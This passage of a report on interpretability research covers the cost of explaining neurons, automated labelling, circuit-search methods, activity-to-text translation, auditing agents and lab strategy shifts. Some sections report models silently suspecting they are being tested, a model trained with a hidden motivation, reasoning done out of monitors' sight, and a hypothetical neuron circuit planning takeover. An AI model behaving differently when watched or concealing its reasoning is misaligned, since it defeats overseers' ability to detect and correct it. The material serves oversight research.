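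The factual comparison has further problems. The Pythia models completed sentences about 84 shared facts, while the Qwen models answered questions about a different set of 230. The study also gives inconsistent figures for how many heads the smallest Qwen model needs, with one in the results table and eight in the text.

Some of the concentration in Qwen may come from how its heads are connected. Venkatesh argues that switching off one set of shared keys and values disrupts every head in the group. One step could then do as much damage as six or seven steps in Pythia. This could account for most of the difference between 6 heads and 22, but not for the difference between 1 head and 50.

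Switching off a head can also break a task without explaining how the model does it. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts was in the first layer. A head that early may do general processing that almost any task needs. Ruling this out would require showing that unrelated tasks still work without the head, but Venkatesh's reported controls switched off other heads or layers instead. The study also did not examine individual feed-forward neurons, although earlier research located many stored facts in the feed-forward blocks.

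Venkatesh suggests that large commercial models may be easier to study than people assume, because most of them share keys and values in some way. This remains a hypothesis, because Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study and uses two other attention designs and hundreds of experts per layer.

### Costs that the parameter count does not determine

Explaining every neuron takes more work as the number of parameters grows, but the model's design also has a large effect. A dense model with K3's 2.8 trillion parameters and GPT-3's ratio of layers to width would have about 30 million neurons. Studying them would take 2,500 person-years, about an eighth of the time needed for K3's neurons.

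The number of features and the amount of training text can grow while the parameter count falls. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 50 times as many tokens as GPT-3, although it has fewer than half as many parameters. Llama 3's training text would take 50 times as long to read, and the model may have learned many more rare concepts. An estimate based on parameters alone would wrongly suggest that Llama 3 takes less work to study in every respect.

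The time needed to study a single behaviour may depend more on the length of the text involved than on the size of the model. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku took one to two hours to read for prompts of tens of words. Kimi K3 always writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it can handle about a million tokens at once. If the work grew in proportion to length, at one to two hours per 50 words, following 10,000 tokens of reasoning (about 7,500 words) would take 150 to 300 hours. A small model that reasons at the same length could take just as long to study.

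## Automated interpretability: methods, costs and accuracy

Labelling all of Kimi K3's neurons by hand would take about 21,000 person-years at ten minutes per neuron. A language model can write the labels much faster, and other software can search for circuits. Newer tools translate a model's internal activity into text, and AI agents can plan and run interpretability experiments. These tools save people a great deal of reading and calculation, but people still have to check whether the results are right.

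### How GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2

In May 2023, OpenAI published explanations that GPT-4 had written for all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2. The method has three steps, the first of which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe in plain terms:

1. **Explanation.** GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's activity on each token, and writes a short phrase saying what the neuron responds to.
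2. **Simulation.** GPT-4 receives only the phrase and some other text, and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each token.
3. **Scoring.** Software compares the predicted activity with the real activity. The main score is the correlation between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a passage has eight tokens, including "May" and "June", and a neuron responds only to "May". If the explanation is "names of months", the simulation predicts equal activity on both. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is 0.65, although one of the two predicted responses is wrong.

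Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Most of these neurons were not very interesting, according to OpenAI. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's activity on them. More capable explainer models also did better, but even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. The method worked poorly on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

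A short phrase describing the input that activates a neuron also leaves out what the neuron does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that responds to full stops could signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or count sentences.

### What automated labels cost

OpenAI described its procedure as quite compute-intensive. Later pipelines reduced the compute needed for scoring. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI asked a model only to judge whether a text activates a feature, so it no longer had to predict a value for every token.

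The table shows what labels would cost under simple assumptions. The pipeline reads and writes 10,000 tokens for each neuron or feature, at $1 per million tokens.

| What needs labels | Number | Person-years by hand | Cost of automated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the largest GPT-2 | 307,200 | 26 | $3,100 |
| Live features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary | 12 million | 1,000 | $120,000 |
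| Neurons in Kimi K3 | 254 million | 21,000 | $2.5 million |
| Hypothetical dictionary for DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 billion | 2.75 million | $330 million |

At $50 an hour, people would charge about $2.1 billion to label K3's neurons, over 800 times as much as the software.

The compute is affordable too. If the explainer is as large as K3, with 104 billion active parameters, labelling K3's neurons takes 2 × 104 billion × 2.54 trillion = 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a little less than it took to train Chinchilla and about 0.1% of the compute used to train a current frontier model. The total grows with the number of labels multiplied by the explainer's active parameters, so it rises quickly if larger models need larger explainers. For now, a large developer could easily pay to label every neuron once, but producing good labels is harder.

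### The claim that most neurons are readable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had started the GPT-4 project at OpenAI and now works at the startup Goodfire, argued that the poor scores of 2023 came mostly from poor tools. He writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the 2023 project had found 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by the most generous measure. When he re-examined 500 randomly chosen neurons from the same model with modern AI tools, about 70% had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

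Results for newer models looked better still. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. He classified about 90% of these cases as having one main job, 7% as having two related jobs, and 2% to 4% as not yet understood. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

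One of Cammarata's examples is the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He was among the researchers who presented it in 2020 as a neuron with several unrelated meanings. He now thinks it detects a V shape. It also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In a language model, he found a neuron that responded to words starting with "pr", to some unreadable web addresses and to some Bengali text. The addresses also contained "pr" words once decoded, as did the Bengali once translated.

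Labelling tools can also make a neuron's behaviour seem less coherent than it is. One neuron responds to text about the Titanic, and many of its seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The labelling tool missed this pattern because it used only the preceding text.

The rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, as the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. The figures come from different models, tools and definitions of success. The comparison within GPT-2 is fairer because the model is the same. With a sample of 500, chance could move the 70% figure by about four percentage points, so the definition of "one main meaning" is a much larger source of doubt. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of Cammarata's examples still have more than one meaning,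 according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

Even if the figures are right, a frontier model would still have many neurons left to explain. If 2% to 4% of K3's neurons remained unexplained, people would have 5 to 10 million to study. At ten minutes each, that would take 420 to 850 person-years, more than the estimate for studying all the neurons in GPT-3.

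Researchers can avoid arguing over definitions by testing whether automated descriptions are useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap used a simple text search or an AI agent to pick neurons in open models, based partly on such descriptions. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. The descriptions are therefore informative, though a developer who already has labelled examples may not need them for detection.

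### Automated searches for circuits

Labels describe single parts of a model. To find a circuit, software also has to identify which parts influence one another, and the amount of compute this takes depends heavily on the method.

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues published an early automated search for circuits. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the signal with the one from a different prompt, and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. The connections left at the end form the circuit.

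A connection here runs from one attention head or feed-forward block to an input of a later one. Each head has three inputs, for its query, key and value, so the number of connections is roughly 1.5 times the square of the number of heads. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections and Chinchilla about 40 million. Testing each one on 128 prompts of 100 tokens would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP for GPT-2 small, which one modern chip could do in a few minutes. For Chinchilla, studying a single behaviour this way would take 7 × 10²² FLOP, or about an eighth of the compute used to train it. Chinchilla has 600 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but the search takes about 730,000 times as much compute, because there are more connections and each one takes more compute to test.

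Attribution patching avoids most of this computation by estimating all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in a part's activity between two prompts by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that activity. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* that a leading version needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each input. For Chinchilla and the same 128 prompts, that is about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, ten million times less than testing every connection. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of parameters and the length of the text. The method is less accurate than testing each connection, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and swapping a signal can be a large one.

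The method that Yin and colleagues propose, CircuitLasso, needs no backward pass. The software runs the model on many inputs and records the activity of each part. For every part, it then looks for a weighted sum of earlier parts that predicts the recorded activity, x, by making this quantity as small as possible:

(x − a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ − …)² + λ × (|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

The first term is the prediction error summed over all the inputs. The second penalises the weights, a, and pushes most of them to exactly zero. The remaining nonzero weights are the connections in the circuit.

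Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 16 artificial tasks with known circuits and on the task of choosing between two names. It recovered the connections about as accurately as attribution patching, in less time. The largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters.

CircuitLasso relies on correlations, so it can connect two parts of a model that respond to the same thing but don't affect each other. Yin and colleagues present the result as a map of the strongest dependencies and do not claim that each connection is causal. A researcher still has to switch parts off to confirm that they matter.

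They also give formulas for the cost of both methods, beyond the first forward pass that the two share. Leaving out the smaller terms, these are:

- attribution patching: 12 × M × S × n × d² × (2 + f)
- CircuitLasso: M × L × (L − 1) × d² / (2√ε)

M is the number of inputs, S the number of layers, n the number of tokens per input, and d the width. The feed-forward blocks expand the list of numbers by a factor of f, usually 4. L is the number of places where the researcher records activity, and ε is the error the fitting program tolerates.

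Doubling a model's width quadruples the computation for both attribution patching and CircuitLasso. Doubling the number of layers doubles it for attribution patching, but quadruples it for CircuitLasso if the researcher records every attention and feed-forward block. CircuitLasso therefore loses some of its advantage in deep models. Chinchilla has 80 layers with two blocks each, so L is 160. CircuitLasso then needs less computation than attribution patching for inputs longer than about 22 tokens if ε is 0.01, or about 220 tokens if ε is 0.0001. These thresholds are approximate because the formulas ignore constant factors.

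Working with features takes even more computation, because a dictionary has many more features than a layer has numbers. The computation needed to compare two layers grows with the square of the dictionary size. Two of the wide Qwen dictionaries, with 131,000 features each, have 17 billion possible connections between them, 16 times as many as two of the narrow ones.

Attribution graphs require a lot of compute up front, because researchers first have to train an auxiliary network for each model. Each feature in this network reads from one layer of the model and can write to every later layer, so the number of weights per feature grows with the model's width and depth.

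| Method | How the compute grows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every connection | Parameters × heads² | One circuit per task |
| Attribution patching | Parameters × length of the text | One circuit per task |
| CircuitLasso on blocks | Width² × layers² | One circuit per task |
| CircuitLasso on features | Features per layer² × pairs of layers | One circuit per task |
| Attribution graphs | Features × width × layers, for training the auxiliary network | One graph per prompt |

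Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026) that a model's own feed-forward neurons describe its computation with as few active parts as a sparse autoencoder does. They also built software that traces circuits directly through the neurons. If this holds for frontier models, researchers could study a new model without first training a sparse autoencoder for it.

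### Translating internal activity into text

Dictionaries and graphs still need someone to interpret them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a model to describe internal activity in ordinary sentences. They made two further copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives the list of numbers from one layer of the original model at one token, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
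2. The second copy receives only this text and tries to rebuild the list of numbers.
3. Software compares the rebuilt list with the original. Training rewards the first copy for text that leads to an accurate reconstruction, and adjusts the second copy to reconstruct more accurately.

The software calculates the score by dividing the error by the error from always guessing the average list, then subtracting the result from one. Before the main training, the researchers taught both copies to work with summaries of the preceding text, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text leaves out 20% to 40% of the variation in the model's activity.

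The score doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the two copies could in principle end up using a code that people can't read. The starting summaries, and a penalty for departing from them, keep the output in normal English.

In another check of the translations, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the translation mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the translation, turned the edited version back into numbers and used the difference to alter the model's activity. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the change worked only about half the time.

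In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers.

The translations also contain false statements. One referred to the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the text the model was reading. The general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and a claim that recurs across several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Errors about the model's reasoning are much harder to check than errors about the text, which are easy to spot.

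Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in one safety test of destructive actions during coding, the method's translations suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested in 16% of cases, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary use. No one can observe the model's suspicions directly, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It fell when they rewrote the tests to look more realistic, which is good evidence that the translations reflect something real but does not show that 16% or 26% is accurate.

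The method takes a lot of compute because it writes hundreds of tokens for every token it examines. At 300 tokens of translation per token, a 10,000-token transcript would produce 3 million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, which would take one person 150 hours to read. People can therefore read only some of the translations, or have another model read most of them.

Tools that need less computation give less detail. The Jacobian lens converts a model's activity into a list of related words using one matrix per layer, which holds the average effect that small changes at that layer have on the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards the noisiest contributions to this average. Applying the lens takes a single matrix multiplication, so it is much easier to run over long texts than a method that writes paragraphs.

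### Agents that run the experiments

An interpretability agent is a language model with tools for studying another model. It can choose an experiment, run it, read the result and try again.

Anthropic tested agents on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to have a hidden motivation, which caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An agent succeeded if it identified the motivation. With translations of the model's internal activity into text, agents succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data that had caused the motivation. With other interpretability tools, they succeeded less than 3% of the time.

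That is a clear improvement, but at least 85% of the investigations still failed. A developer could run an agent many times. At a success rate of 12%, 20 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of producing at least one right answer, but on average about 18 of the answers would be wrong. Someone would then have to separate the right answers from the wrong ones without knowing in advance what a right answer looks like.

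Researchers can also test an agent by asking it to reproduce a circuit that experts have already explained, as Haklay and colleagues did with six published circuits. This test is weak if the experts were partly wrong, and some of the published labels did not fit the attention heads' behaviour on ordinary text. The original papers may also have been in the agent's training data.

### Changes of strategy at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

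Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team now chooses specific safety problems that it is well placed to solve and measures its progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised safety tests as an influential example of such work.

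Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). The team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable parts and describe how they interact, but it now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, while translating a model's activity into text was proving tractable. Tools that do this translation already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

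The shift was partly a response to more capable models. Developers have relied on reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, to notice bad behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers also needed to find out why models had acted as they did in several incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems. A team can investigate a particular incident without explaining every neuron.

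Cammarata, by contrast, suggests that a whole network might be easier to understand than one selected part. He argues that larger models have more specialised neurons, which are easier to recognise, and that each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours can be doing. He calls this argument highly speculative. The two laboratories' changes of strategy show that well-funded teams expected faster progress from narrower questions, but they do not refute his argument.

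### Why a good score can be misleading

OpenAI's score measures how well an explanation predicts a neuron's activity on a sample of text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies two stricter tests to the same GPT-4 explanations. The first is whether the neuron responds to every text that mentions the concept and to no other text. The "names of months" explanation above would fail this test, despite its score of 0.65. The second is whether changing the neuron's activity changes what the model does with the concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates on the first test, and changing the activity of the neurons they described had little or no effect in the second.

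This is strong evidence against relying on the scores from 2023, but weaker evidence about current labels, which come from better explainers and often from newer models. The distinction between the two tests still matters, because a label that correctly predicts when a neuron is active may be wrong about what the neuron does.

Automated methods can also find patterns where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares interpretability with brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested so many points in the brain that some matched by chance, and the standard analysis of the time did not correct for this. The paper reviews evidence that several interpretability methods, including sparse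 autoencoders, give plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.

The risk of false results grows with the size of the model. If a search for neurons related to deception wrongly accepts one unrelated neuron in 1,000, it will produce about 300 false results in the largest GPT-2 and 254,000 in Kimi K3. Meloux and colleagues recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate with a margin of error and testing it against explicit alternatives. One such test is to run the same method on an untrained network. People have to decide which alternatives are worth ruling out, but software can do the calculations.

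The explainer is a large model that nobody fully understands. If it has the same blind spot as the model under study, its labels may leave out what a researcher needs to know. Activity-to-text tools are especially prone to this because both copies they add start from the model being explained. Using a different model as the explainer reduces the risk, but models trained on similar web text may share many faults. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this research.

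### How much human work remains

As with the documents in a training set, a random sample of 1,000 labels is enough to estimate how good the labels are on average. This part of the human effort therefore barely grows with the model. Checking the sample takes 11 to 15 hours at the 40 to 55 seconds per label that the experts in *DECODE* needed, or about a month of full-time work at ten minutes per label.

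A researcher who knows the average error rate still does not know which labels are wrong. If 95% of labels are right and the errors are independent, an explanation that relies on 34 features, the average in the hand-annotated graphs that Patel and colleagues studied, has only a 17% chance of containing no wrong label. But checking those 34 labels at ten minutes each takes less than six hours. When a question is important, people have time to check every part of the answer, and software can do the routine labelling elsewhere.

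This division of labour is the best reply to the claim that large models are beyond human study, but it depends on the software to choose what people look at. If the search for deception returned 254,000 false results, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 21 person-years, so researchers would need a stricter filter. That filter would miss more of the neurons that matter, which people would then never review.

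Accurate labels for single neurons may not be enough either. Nanda gives the example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects but, when active together with a neuron for socks, is also part of a plan to take over the world. A person who checked each neuron separately would find nothing wrong with either label. K3's 254 million neurons form about 3 × 10¹⁶ pairs, which is too many for people to check and far too many for a language model at 10,000 tokens per pair.
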